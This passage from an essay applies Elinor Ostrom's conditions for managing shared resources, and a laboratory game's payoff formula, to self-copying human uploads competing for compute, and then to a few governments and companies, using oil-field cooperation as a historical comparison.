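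Ostrom's conditions would be hard to meet too. She says people usually organise only after they notice that a resource is becoming scarce, and may fail to adapt in time if conditions change quickly. Farmers can watch a canal get lower over several dry seasons, but uploads who doubled their numbers every month would go from using an eighth of the available compute to all of it in three months.

Copying would also increase the number of players. In the laboratory game, n players who each act in their own interest together earn 4n/(n + 1)² of the highest possible profit, which is about 39% for eight players. If each of the eight doubled three times, the resulting 64 players would earn only 6%. The loss might be smaller if the copies of one person trusted one another enough to act together, since eight families who each made a single decision would still earn 39%. A player with enough copies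 could also outvote the others on the fines.

The findings may apply better to governments and companies than to individual uploads. Only a few governments and companies can launch thousands of satellites or make advanced chips, and they can watch one another's rockets and factories. But even a small group may not cooperate. When American oil companies drilled into the same underground pool, they cooperated voluntarily only when there were fewer than five of them. Groups of ten or twelve cooperated only when state law made them, and the hundreds of companies in the East Texas field did not cooperate at all.
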